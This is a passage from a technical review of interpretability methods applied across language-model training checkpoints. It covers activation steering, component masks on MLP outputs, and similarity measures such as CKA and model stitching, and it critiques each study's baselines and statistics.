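Sample replies from the finished chat model suggest that the result depends on how strongly the model is steered. At a strength of 40, steering the last seven layers towards happiness had no visible effect, while steering the last eleven made the reply gushing. With fifteen layers and a strength of 60, the model mostly repeated the words "share" and "happy". Sadness also had no visible effect at seven layers and a clear one at eleven, but seven layers were enough for anger to produce abuse. Anger may therefore have become steerable before sadness because it needs a smaller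 push. This explanation is tentative because it rests on single replies, but testing several strengths at each checkpoint would check it.

The rating scale also favours late checkpoints. A reply scores highly if it resembles the finished model's anger, so an early checkpoint that expressed anger differently could score too low.

She and her colleagues also steered the model towards correct answers on four sets of exam questions. Steering lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later, although on the two sets from the ARC science exam it did so only at the last checkpoint.

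### Steering Pythia along a probe's direction

Xun used a much gentler method on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The public files for the 2.8-billion-parameter model contain duplicates, so Xun used a checked copy. At each of eight checkpoints, Xun trained a logistic probe on four types of task and added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, at the layer where the probe performed best. Xun then measured the margin between the right answer's score and the highest other score.

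The probes scored an AUC of at least 0.98 on test data in every model from step 1,000 onwards. Steering, by contrast, stayed within two standard deviations of the random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. This table summarises the z values at each checkpoint:

| Step | Average z over six models | Models with positive z | Results beyond ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.32 | 0 | 1 negative |
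| 2,000 | −1.47 | 0 | 3 negative |
| 4,000 | −0.05 | 2 | none |
| 8,000 | +0.48 | 4 | 1 positive |
| 16,000 | +0.30 | 3 | none |
| 32,000 | +0.72 | 6 | none |
| 64,000 | +0.01 | 3 | none |
| 143,000 | +0.15 | 3 | none |

The early harm is probably real. All 12 values at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, which would happen by chance about once in 4,000 if the results were independent. The one significant positive result, for the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, is much weaker evidence, because about two of 48 results would fall beyond ±2 by chance and the effect was gone by step 16,000. Xun makes no claim about its timing.

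From step 4,000 onwards, the 36 values average +0.27. Treating them as independent gives a combined z of about 1.6, which is too weak to establish a benefit but doesn't rule out a small one.

The onset tests described earlier were indeterminate. The slope of onset against model size was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87. Three of the six models met the criterion for a consistent course of development over training, one of them by a margin of 5.8 × 10⁻¹².

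Steering never starts to work reliably in the models Xun tested, so there is no delay to measure between representations becoming readable and becoming causal, even though the paper's title says they become readable "before they become causal". Xun also reports that reading came before steering in all 11 "pattern-1" units (a unit is one task type in one model at one checkpoint). But Xun defines pattern-1 units as those whose milestones occur in the canonical order, so the perfect score may largely reflect this selection.

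### Whether a push of length 1 is too weak

A push of fixed length can be large relative to the activations at one checkpoint and small at another. Xun measured the typical size of the activations' component along the probe's direction. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. A push of length 1 was about 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. Steering may have done harm at the first two checkpoints because the pushes moved the activations far outside their normal range.

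The late pushes were small but not negligible, and their effects were tiny. At the end of training, the push changed the 12-billion-parameter model's margin by about 0.002. If the effect grew in proportion to the push, a push as large as the natural component would change the margin by about 0.005. A modestly larger push would therefore not make this direction important.

The effect of a push may not be proportional to its size, though. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved the activations after the first layer from their values on one prompt to their values on another. For dissimilar prompts, the output changed sharply around the middle of the move and hardly at all before or after. This pattern was absent in untrained OLMo models and became more pronounced during training. A short push can therefore have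 less effect at a later checkpoint even if the model relies on the concept as much as before.

Xun answers the objection about strength with dose–response curves, which plot the effect of steering at several strengths. The curves were flat in every combination where steering had no detectable effect, but the paper doesn't list the strengths. A flat curve up to a strength of 100 would be strong evidence that the direction itself is ineffective, but a flat curve up to 2 would provide little evidence about the push that She and colleagues used. Comparing the probe's direction with random directions of the same length doesn't rule out insufficient strength, because both pushes could be too weak.

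The measurement also gets less precise as the models grow. Xun treats an effect as unresolved if it is smaller than the typical effect of a random push. That limit was 0.029 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 for the 12-billion-parameter model, while the largest effect in the study was 0.016. By this rule, most or all of the results for the two largest models are unresolved, including the positive one.

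The best evidence that the probe's direction is wrong comes from the 2.8-billion-parameter model. By the end of training, the model's own answer scores separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.968, so it was clearly using the information. Pushing along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect (z = −0.56). The model may read the answer along another direction, as in the two-entry example, or from another layer.

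Xun repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo-2 and found the same pattern with smaller magnitudes. Concepts were readable from the earliest checkpoint, but steering had no detectable effect. Because the replication covered fewer than three sizes, the preregistered rules capped its verdict at "weak". The replication makes it less likely that the pattern is due to a peculiarity of Pythia, but it can't show whether the method would detect a working direction, because it used the same method.

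### Image models that respond to steering first

Earlier work on small image generators introduced the idea that steering can bring out a concept before ordinary prompts do. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which was not in the training data.

The models received each request as a vector that encoded colour and size. The researchers steered by strengthening the "blue" part of this vector's internal encoding and weakening the "large" part. In all five training runs, this produced small blue circles from about step 6,000. With ordinary requests, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others failed. Asking for a stronger blue than any in training worked at about the same time as steering.

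A further experiment helps explain the delay. Park and colleagues took the part of the finished model that encodes requests and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this change, ordinary requests began to work at about the same point in training as steering. The early checkpoints could therefore already draw the combination but did not yet translate the request into the right internal form.

In a more extreme case, a model trained on photographs of faces, but none of women in hats, did not learn to produce women in hats on request in 2 million steps, though steering could produce them from around step 500,000.

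The comparison somewhat favors steering, because the researchers tried 16 combinations of strengths (four for "blue" and four for "large") against one ordinary request. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, since none of the 16 worked reliably before about step 6,000. The models were also much simpler than language models, and their training data were designed to make one combination of concepts hard to request.

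### Why the studies find different orders

| | She and colleagues | Xun | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | First principal component | Probe weights | The model's encoding of "blue" and "large" |
| Strength | 40 | 1, plus an unlisted range | 16 combinations |
| Place | Top 10 layers | One layer | Encoding of the request |
| Checkpoints | Briefly fine-tuned | Unmodified | Unmodified |
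| Outcome | Anger rated by ChatGPT | Margin of the right answer | Colour and size of the circle |
| Order found | Prompting works, then steering | Probe reads, steering not detected | Steering works, then prompting |

The studies by She and colleagues and by Park and colleagues seem to disagree about whether steering or prompting works first, but their prompts differ greatly in difficulty. Angry text is common in a language model's training data, whereas Park's models had never seen a small blue circle. The same model could plausibly respond to prompts first for a familiar concept and to steering first for an unfamiliar combination. Park's study also searched over steering strengths, which makes steering seem to work earlier, while She's used a single fixed strength, which may make it seem to work later.

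The two language-model studies steered at very different strengths. A principal component normally has length 1, so She and colleagues added a vector of length 40 in each of ten layers. If the ten vectors pointed the same way and later layers passed them on unchanged, they would add up to a length of 400, compared with 1 in Xun's main test. In their section on limitations, She and colleagues instead give about 10 as the most effective strength for Crystal and about 3 for Amber, LLM360's other 7-billion-parameter model. Even at a strength of 10, the total length would be 100 under the same assumptions. The models' activations may differ in scale, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but no one could have predicted the effect of She and colleagues' steering from Xun's result.

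Fine-tuning the checkpoints could move the onset in either direction. It may teach a checkpoint to give coherent replies that steering can then alter, or it may strengthen the emotion directions. The onset at 68% therefore reflects both the checkpoint and its fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning is unclear. It is described as a tenth of the dataset, which would be about 46 million tokens, but the listed settings allow for only about half a million.

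The studies also disagree about whether good separation is enough for steering to work. Xun's concepts were almost perfectly readable from step 1,000 and still didn't respond to steering. But a probe can separate two groups by cancelling noise, even when they overlap heavily along the difference of means, as in the two-entry example. Separation along the steering direction may therefore predict steering better than probe accuracy does.

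Pythia models do respond to steering on some tasks in the same period. In the experiment by Ravulapalli and Chadha described earlier, steering towards the correct answer fixed most of the errors at step 8,000. So an early Pythia checkpoint can respond strongly if the direction and strength of the steering suit the task.

### What a null result says about use

A null steering result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. It shows only that adding one direction, at certain strengths and places, did not change a particular outcome detectably more than adding random directions did. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts, success depended heavily on the prompt, the concept, the model and the settings.

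Steering can fail even when the model needs the concept. In the small French network, units a and b must add up to 2, so raising a alone to its normal value of 1 on an English text does nothing.

Steering with the difference of means can fail too. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) studied how finished language models represent relations between shapes in technical drawings, such as two lines being parallel. Probes detected the relations well. The researchers then steered three of the models towards "parallel" at strengths from 0.5 to 8. At the highest strength, at most 7% of answers changed to "parallel", and random directions worked about as well. Fine-tuning on 400 examples raised the models' scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on several context-dependent features, which a single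 shared direction would miss. Fine-tuning can create new features, so its success doesn't prove that the original models could have used the information.

Failing to detect an effect also doesn't show that it is negligible. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia at the end of training, z was +1.22, with a rough 95% interval from −0.7 to +3.2, which includes both no effect and a clear one. To call an effect negligible, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then show that the whole interval lies below that size.

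A null result is much more informative with a positive control, an intervention at the same checkpoint that does change the output. The researcher could replace the whole activation at the steered layer with one from a prompt where the concept is present. If this changes the answer and the steering direction doesn't, the layer contains information the model uses, but the chosen direction doesn't capture it. If neither changes the answer, the model may use the concept at another layer or token, or may not use it for that task.

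It also helps to scale each push to the gap between the two groups' averages at that checkpoint, using strengths of perhaps half, one, two and four times the gap. If the curve stays flat over this range for both the difference of means and the probe's direction, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't respond to the concept along either direction at that layer. Removing the concept, along with any likely substitutes, would then test whether the model depends on it in some other way.

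## Testing whether a few components are enough

Removing or steering a concept tests whether it can affect the output. Bernas and colleagues tested whether a few components of an activation are enough by keeping only those and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Restricted loss does the same for the small addition network, where researchers already know which components to keep. They don't know this in advance for a language model, so an algorithm has to choose the components at each checkpoint.

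### From a block's output to a masked copy

The method works on the output of one MLP block at one checkpoint:

1. Record the block's output h on about 8,000 texts, at one token per text. This is the last token for models that predict the next word, and a hidden word for models that fill in gaps.
2. Split the outputs into components, so that h ≈ b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … Each v is a fixed direction, each u is the amount of it on a given text, and b is a constant.
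3. Give each component a gate z between 0 and 1, which makes the masked copy ĥ = b + z₁u₁v₁ + z₂u₂v₂ + … On 4,000 other texts, adjust the gates to minimise damage to a chosen target + 0.001 × (z₁ + z₂ + …).
4. On 3,000 further texts, put ĥ in place of h, run the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

The second term in step 3 is a sparsity penalty, which closes any gate that doesn't reduce the damage enough. The mask is soft, so a gate of 0.3 keeps 30% of its component. Four gates of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 keep 1.5 of 4 components, or 37.5% of capacity.

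Bernas and colleagues used four methods to split the outputs into components. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the outputs' squared length as possible. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components whose amounts are statistically independent. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) shifts the outputs so that no entry is negative, then allows only non-negative amounts and directions. SemiNMF also requires non-negative amounts but allows directions to have negative entries. Each method used about half as many components as the activation has entries, from 257 in the smallest model to 1,025 in the largest. A sparse autoencoder usually has far more features.

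### Three things a mask can preserve

The first target is the activation itself. The damage is the squared distance between h and ĥ, divided by the variance of h.

The second is what a fitted readout can predict from the block's output. The researchers train a linear map (with a constant) from that output to the model's own final prediction head, so that the map and the head together predict the right word. The mask then has to preserve those predictions. This is close to a probe, because it measures what someone could read from the activation.

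The third is the model's own predictions. Here ĥ passes through the model's real remaining layers, and the damage is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Only this target concerns what the model uses. (A fourth target, for rebuilding the final checkpoint from an earlier one, concerns mapping between checkpoints.)

The second and third targets differ in their inputs as well as their readouts. The fitted readout receives only the block's output. The model's real later layers also receive the rest of the residual stream, which still contains the contributions of every other block. A mask can therefore discard a lot of information without affecting the predictions, because the same information reaches the later layers through the rest of the stream.

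### What the masks kept

The study covers three Pythia models, OLMo-1B, two sizes of EuroBERT and ModernCamemBERT. The last three fill in hidden words. With eight checkpoints, six layers and four decompositions, each model has 192 masks per target. The table gives the median over the seven models of each model's own median:

| Target | Capacity kept | Relative KL | Accuracy lost (points) | Reconstruction error |
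|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| Fitted readout | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| Model's predictions | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |

Relative KL is the KL divergence divided by the model's original cross-entropy. For a model with a cross-entropy of 3, a relative KL of 0.020 is a KL divergence of 0.06.

The headline result is that 6.6% of capacity is enough to keep the predictions nearly unchanged, with a relative KL of 0.020. However, these two figures come from different models. The smaller EuroBERT kept 6.6% of its capacity and had a relative KL of 0.005, while Pythia-410M kept 10.1% and had a relative KL of 0.020.

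Masks chosen to preserve predictions did so less well than masks chosen to rebuild the activation. In matched comparisons, their KL divergence was typically about 2.5 times as high, because they gave up some accuracy to use far fewer components. The penalty determines this tradeoff. Each gate adds 0.001 to the loss whatever the target, so a component is worth keeping if it accounts for a thousandth of the block's variance, when the target is reconstruction, or reduces the KL divergence by 0.001, when the target is predictions.

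These two thresholds have no common scale. If closing every gate in a block produced a KL divergence of only 0.05, the best mask couldn't keep more than 50 components, because the penalty for keeping more would by itself exceed 0.05. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats would multiply its values by 1.44 and allow the best mask to keep more components. The elevenfold gap between 73.0% and 6.6% therefore depends partly on the units.

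A fairer comparison counts the components needed at the same level of damage to the predictions. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares sparse autoencoders trained to rebuild activations with others trained to preserve the model's output. At similar increases in cross-entropy, those trained to rebuild activations needed about 74, 69 and 163 active features per token in three layers, while those trained to preserve the output needed 33, 28 and 62. Preserving predictions therefore does take fewer components, but in that setting the difference was a factor of 2.2 to 2.6.

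### Why small errors can matter more than large ones

A mask that rebuilds the activation badly can still preserve the predictions. The mathematics is short and starts from the readout's scores. Suppose an edit changes the score of token i, whose original probability is pᵢ, by δᵢ. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is exactly

KL = ln(Σ pᵢe^δᵢ) − Σ pᵢδᵢ

For small changes, e^δ ≈ 1 + δ + δ²/2. The terms in δ cancel, which leaves

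KL ≈ ½ [Σ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σ pᵢδᵢ)²]

This is half the variance of the score changes, with more weight on likely tokens. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the result, as it should. For the deleted direction in the earlier Colosseum example, the formula gives 0.076, close to the exact value of 0.085.

The next step is to get from the scores back to the edited layer. If Δ = ĥ − h is the error that the mask leaves, and J is the matrix of slopes of the scores with respect to the activation, then the score changes are roughly JΔ. Substituting this gives

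KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀGΔ, where G = JᵀSJ

S is the matrix that computes the variance in the previous formula. For an error of length r in a given direction, the result is simply

KL ≈ ½ × g × r²

where g is the curvature in that direction, a measure of how sensitive the predictions are to it. Reconstruction error treats g as the same everywhere. Here are two masks that leave different errors:

| | Length of error | Squared error | Curvature | KL |
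|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A | 10 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Mask B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Judged by reconstruction, B is 100 times better. Judged by predictions, A is 10 times better.

Real models do have curvatures that differ this much. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to choose steering directions. In its tests on GPT-2 Small, curvature fell by a factor of more than a million within the first few hundred directions. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) added random errors to the outputs of MLP blocks and found that the length of an error only weakly predicted its effect on the loss. The effect of a given error could vary a thousandfold with its direction. Across the 48 crosscoders in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), reconstruction error also had a correlation of only 0.08 with the improvement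 in the model's tool calls.

The formula holds for small errors, but the masks chosen for predictions leave large errors. The curvature can change along a long edit, as in the experiments where the output stayed nearly constant and then shifted abruptly partway. Bernas and colleagues prove a bound on what the approximation leaves out, but they didn't measure the curvatures in their seven models. They describe this account of their results as an intuition.

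### Opposite trends in Pythia and EuroBERT

Within a fixed layer, the KL divergence of the masked Pythia models rose steadily over training, with rank correlations with checkpoint order between 0.83 and 1.00 for all three targets. In the smaller EuroBERT, the divergence fell, with correlations from −0.79 to −0.62. Results for the larger EuroBERT were mixed. The table shows the ratio of the last checkpoint's value to the first's, using medians over layers and decompositions.

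| Model | Activation masks: KL | Activation masks: reconstruction error | Prediction masks: KL | Prediction masks: capacity kept (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | × 4.7 | × 1.0 | × 2.5 | +32 |
| Pythia-160M | × 5.5 | × 1.1 | × 2.7 | +25 |
| Pythia-410M | × 2.3 | × 0.9 | × 2.0 | +28 |
| EuroBERT-210M | × 0.1 | × 0.7 | × 0.2 | −3 |
| EuroBERT-610M | × 0.5 | × 0.9 | × 0.5 | 0 |

The activation masks are easier to interpret. In Pythia-160M, they missed about the same fraction of the block's variance at the end of training as at the start, but the missing part changed the predictions over five times as much. Either the later layers became more sensitive to this block or the block's output grew. Either way, the predictions came to depend more on how the output varies from text to text. The prediction masks are consistent with this, because by the end they needed far more components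 and still damaged the predictions more. In EuroBERT-210M, this dependence seems to have weakened.

The training task alone doesn't explain the difference between Pythia, which predicts the next word, and EuroBERT, which fills in hidden ones, because ModernCamemBERT also fills in hidden words and its KL divergence rose. The model families also differ in their data and tokenizers. The first checkpoint was at step 1,000 for the two smaller Pythia models and step 10,000 for Pythia-410M and both EuroBERTs, so the study doesn't cover the rapid changes at the start of training.

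### Whether the predictions need the block at all

A reconstruction error of 1 is what a researcher would get by ignoring the text and replacing the block's output with its average. The prediction masks come close to this in most of the models:

| Model | Components kept (sum of gates) | Relative KL | Reconstruction error | Empty masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 120 of 257 | 0.051 | 0.530 | 0% |
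| Pythia-160M | 88 of 385 | 0.040 | 0.807 | 1.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 52 of 513 | 0.020 | 0.974 | 12.5% |
| OLMo-1B | 6 of 1,025 | 0.033 | 0.995 | 21.4% |
| EuroBERT-210M | 25 of 385 | 0.005 | 0.861 | 13.0% |
| EuroBERT-610M | 16 of 577 | 0.015 | 0.959 | 10.4% |
| ModernCamemBERT | 3 of 385 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 31.2% |

Two explanations fit these numbers. The masks may have found the few directions that matter, which account for little of the variance. Or the predictions may barely depend on the block, so almost any mask would pass. The idle unit in the small French network is an extreme case of the second explanation. A mask that keeps none of it would pass, so by this test zero components are enough.

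The empty masks point towards the second explanation, though less strongly than they seem to. A mask counts as empty if no gate is above one half, but the researchers ran the model with the soft gates, so an "empty" mask can still let components through partially, such as ten components at 0.2 each.

For ICA, the constant b is the block's average output, so a mask with every gate closed replaces the output with that average on every text. In ModernCamemBERT, the median ICA mask kept 0.0% of capacity after rounding, which is less than a fifth of one component, and the median relative KL was 0.006. The model therefore typically made nearly the same predictions when the block's output was almost constant. This gives little evidence about which components are sufficient, because the typical mask kept hardly any.

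The small increase in cross-entropy doesn't settle whether a few components are enough either. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) deleted whole layers of GPT-2-Medium, including their attention heads. Deleting one middle layer raised perplexity (e to the power of the cross-entropy) by 5.1–6.5%, or cross-entropy by about 2%. The prediction masks in Pythia-410M also raised cross-entropy by a median of 2%. The comparison is rough, because Garcia chose layers that looked redundant and the models and texts differ. But it shows that cross-entropy can rise this little even when a model loses everything a layer does.

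The intervention is also limited. Bernas and colleagues kept one token per text, so they seem to have edited the block's output only at that token. The block's unedited output at earlier tokens would still reach the prediction through attention in later layers.

There is some evidence that the masks keep important components. Bernas and colleagues measured how sensitive the loss was to each gate. The non-empty prediction masks kept a median of 7.3% of components, which held 49% of the total squared sensitivity. But selecting the same number of components by size alone captured slightly more of that sensitivity. A component can also be large because it supplies the block's average output, in which case keeping it preserves a constant rather than information about the text.

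*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates why these tests need a baseline. Paulo and Belrose replaced one MLP block of Pythia-160M with a sparse network, then had another language model predict its features from written explanations. The rewritten model had the same loss as a Pythia checkpoint from 10–15% of the way through training. But setting the block's output to zero gave a similar loss, so the explanations had contributed almost nothing.

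### Replacing the block with a constant

Replacing the block's output with a constant and measuring the KL divergence would decide between the two explanations. If the divergence is about as low with the constant as with the mask, the mask's components don't explain the low divergence. Bernas and colleagues don't report this baseline in the paper or its appendix. The ICA result above is close to it, but covers only one model and one decomposition.

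As with removing a single feature, the choice of constant matters. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using whichever constant does the least damage. No constant carries information about the text, so any extra damage from a worse one comes from giving the later layers misleading input. For the median component on the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 Small, the best constant did a third as much damage as the average and a ninth as much as zero.

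Finding it takes little compute. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the average and adjusts it by gradient descent for at most 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate data no longer improves.

A researcher can then report how much of the gap the mask closes:

share recovered = 1 − KL with the mask / KL with the best constant

Suppose the mask gives a KL divergence of 0.02. If the best constant gives 0.40, the mask recovers 95% of what the block contributes, and it is reasonable to call its components sufficient. If the constant gives 0.025, the mask recovers only 20%. A negative percentage would mean the constant does better than the mask. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) corrects its measure of faithfulness in the same way, by subtracting the score of a model in which every component is set to its average value.

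The baseline needs to be measured at every layer and checkpoint because the effect of removing a block varies widely. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reports that zeroing the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small raised perplexity by 10% on one group of tokens and 43% on another. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) reports that in Gemma-4, which takes both images and text as input, zeroing three middle MLP blocks raised the loss by 0.04 at image tokens and 0.68 at text tokens. Zeroing one of the three at image tokens slightly lowered the loss.

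Measuring the baseline throughout training would also help explain the trends in Pythia. If the damage from the constant rose as fast as the damage from the masks, the block only became more important. If the damage from the constant rose more slowly, the block's contribution also became harder to capture with few components.

Random masks are a useful second control because they test whether the choice of components matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits (sets of connections that carry out a task) with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. An equivalent test for the masks would shuffle the gates among the components, and also try keeping only the largest components. Bernas and colleagues compared the sensitivity scores of their masks with those of the largest components, but didn't run the model with only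 those components.

### One penalty and no onset dates

Bernas and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 per gate throughout, so each mask gives only one point on the curve relating the number of components to the damage. Two models might need equally many components to reach a relative KL of 0.01 and still get very different masks at this penalty. The penalty also adds up over all the gates, so it affects wide models more. The total penalty for keeping every component is 0.257 in Pythia-70M and 1.025 in OLMo-1B. The OLMo-1B penalty is larger than the reconstruction error of about 1 from replacing the output with its average, which may be why even its activation masks kept only 20.8% of components.

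The study also used only one training run per model, so we can't tell whether a trend is typical of Pythia or peculiar to these runs. It masked one block at a time, which can hide redundancy between blocks. In Garcia's deletions, removing layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2-Medium one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which sum to 17.0%, but removing all three together raised it by 22.3%. Applying the masks to all six blocks at once would be a harder test.

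Bernas and colleagues say they don't estimate the first checkpoint at which concepts become functionally sufficient, although their paper's title suggests that question. They set no threshold for "nearly unchanged", and they didn't save which components each mask selected, so nobody can follow a component from one checkpoint to the next.

One way to set a threshold is to compare the masked model with its own earlier checkpoints. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this for a model rebuilt from the parts of its weights that matter on each input. The rebuilt model mostly wrote text similar to the original's, but its loss was no better than the original's had been after 11.8% of its training compute. A rebuilt model can therefore produce similar text while lacking most of what the original gained from training.

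The onset might then be defined as the first checkpoint at which a mask with at most 10% of the components recovers at least 90% of the gap to the best constant. The rule would also need a minimum gap size, because the ratio means little when the constant does almost no harm. A rule based only on low KL divergence would give the wrong answer in Pythia. The masked models' KL was lowest at the earliest checkpoints, so the rule would place the onset at the start of training, when the predictions probably depended least on these blocks.

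## Mapping an early checkpoint onto the final model

Masks test which parts of an activation are needed for a checkpoint's predictions, but they don't connect one checkpoint to another. Researchers fit an alignment map from an early checkpoint's activations to the final model's to test whether the early checkpoint already has the final model's concepts. If the mapped activations work in the final model, those concepts may already have existed at the early checkpoint. But a flexible map can also build the concepts from whatever the early checkpoint contains, so the more flexible the map is, the weaker the evidence that they were already there.

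### Four kinds of map

Let Y hold the early checkpoint's activations on a set of texts, with one row per text, and let X hold the final model's activations on the same texts. The table lists four ways to map Y to X, starting with the most constrained. Its third column assumes activations with 768 entries.

| Map | What it can do | Fitted numbers | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct cosine) | Nothing | 0 | The concept has the same direction at both checkpoints |
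| Rotation | Turn or mirror all activations together | 294,528 | The concepts have the same arrangement and relative strengths |
| Affine map | Also stretch, shrink and mix directions, and add a constant | 590,592 | Linear probes on the early activations can predict the final ones |
| Stitching layer | The same, but fitted to make the output correct | 590,592 | The final model's later layers can get correct answers from recoded early activations |

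Comparing checkpoints from one run directly makes sense because training changes the same weights gradually. He et al. relied on this when they applied the final readout to a step-1,000 activation without mapping it first. But a low cosine similarity is hard to interpret because it may only mean that a concept's direction has changed, as happens to many concepts in Pythia around step 1,000.

A rotation allows for such a move. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix Q that minimises

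‖X − YQ‖², with QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q means that it preserves all lengths and angles. If French text shifts the early activation by 0.1 and the final one by 3, while other concepts are equally strong at both checkpoints, no rotation can turn the early shift into the final one.

An affine map, X ≈ YB + c, can multiply the faint French signal by 30, along with any noise in the same direction. Each column of B is a linear probe that predicts one entry of the final activation, so the map is 768 probes trained together. Like other probes, it can assemble a concept from the words in the text, even if the early checkpoint never formed that concept.

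Both kinds of map also need testing on new texts. With 768 entries per activation vector and only 700 texts, an affine map can usually fit the final activations perfectly, even if the early ones are random numbers.

### SVCCA and CKA

Older work mostly summarised the similarity of two networks in a single score. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced one such score and used it to compare image networks during training with their finished versions. The method has two steps. It first applies singular value decomposition to each set of activations and keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. It then uses canonical correlation analysis to find pairs of directions, one from each network, that correlate as strongly as possible. If the smaller set has m directions and the correlations are ρ₁ to ρₘ, then

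SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

Layers near the input reached their final form first, and later layers mostly followed in order.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. After subtracting each column's average from X and Y, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two networks place the texts in the same arrangement.

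Rotating either network's activations, or multiplying them all by one number, leaves both CKA and SVCCA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes CKA, but not SVCCA if SVCCA's first step keeps the same set of directions.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA picked that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for SVCCA. The gap was much less clear in transformers, where every measure did better than chance.

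Finding the right layer doesn't require every concept to match. Suppose the final model's activation has two independent parts, one for the subject of the text, with variance 100, and one for sarcasm, with variance 1. The early checkpoint has exactly the same subject part but no sarcasm part.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| SVCCA | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 |
| Share of the final activation's variance that a linear map explains | 0.99 |
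| Procrustes score | 0.94 |
| Share of the sarcasm part that a linear map explains | 0 |

SVCCA misses the difference entirely because the subject part holds 99.01% of the variance, so the first step discards sarcasm. CKA keeps sarcasm but weights each direction by its variance in both networks:

CKA = 100² / (100 × √(100² + 1²)) = 0.99995

The Procrustes score is based on the angle between the two sets of activations after the best rotation. Here the angle is 5.7 degrees, which gives 0.94 on a scale where 90 degrees scores 0. The missing concept lowers this score more, but 0.94 would still look like a good match. Only the separate test for sarcasm, in the last row, reveals the problem.

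The same thing happens with real data. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and adjusted them until they scored as highly similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. On one dataset, the numbers reached a CKA near 1 while a decoder still recovered less about the animal's task from them than from the recordings. Optimizing for Procrustes captured low-variance directions much earlier. They also found that no single score counts as good for every dataset. A Procrustes score of 0.5 might be enough for one dataset, while another needed 0.8.

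Unrelated activations can also get high similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić show mathematically in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that chance similarity grows with the number of entries divided by the number of texts. For two sets of independent random activations with 768 equally variable entries, linear CKA is about 0.43 with 1,000 texts and 0.09 with 8,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so researchers have to measure the chance level rather than calculate it from a formula.

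### Model stitching and its critics

In model stitching, a researcher joins the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver) and trains only a small layer between them. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. The result is a penalty:

stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the intact receiver

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, argue that model stitching is more useful than CKA. Adding 1,000 random, useless entries to an activation lowers its CKA, but a stitching layer can give them zero weight. The stitching penalty is also measured in practical terms, such as three more errors per hundred images, and it can differ between the two directions of stitching.

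Bansal and colleagues tried stitching on checkpoints of one image classifier, joining its first layers from epoch 40, 80 or 160 to its last layers from epoch 80. The stitched network did better when the first layers came from a later epoch. They conclude that representations improve during training in a way that stays compatible with earlier ones. But their earliest checkpoint was from epoch 40, a quarter of the way to the last one, so the test leaves out the period when compatibility is most in doubt.

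Bansal and colleagues also tested an untrained sender to check that the stitching layer alone didn't account for their results. The penalty was high, especially in later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also uses an untrained sender, and treats the result as a measure of how much the stitching layer learns by itself.

But a trained sender can pass this control and still share nothing relevant with the receiver. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to name background colours and another to recognise handwritten digits. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network using images without digits, where each colour stood for one digit. The stitched network scored 100%, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task.

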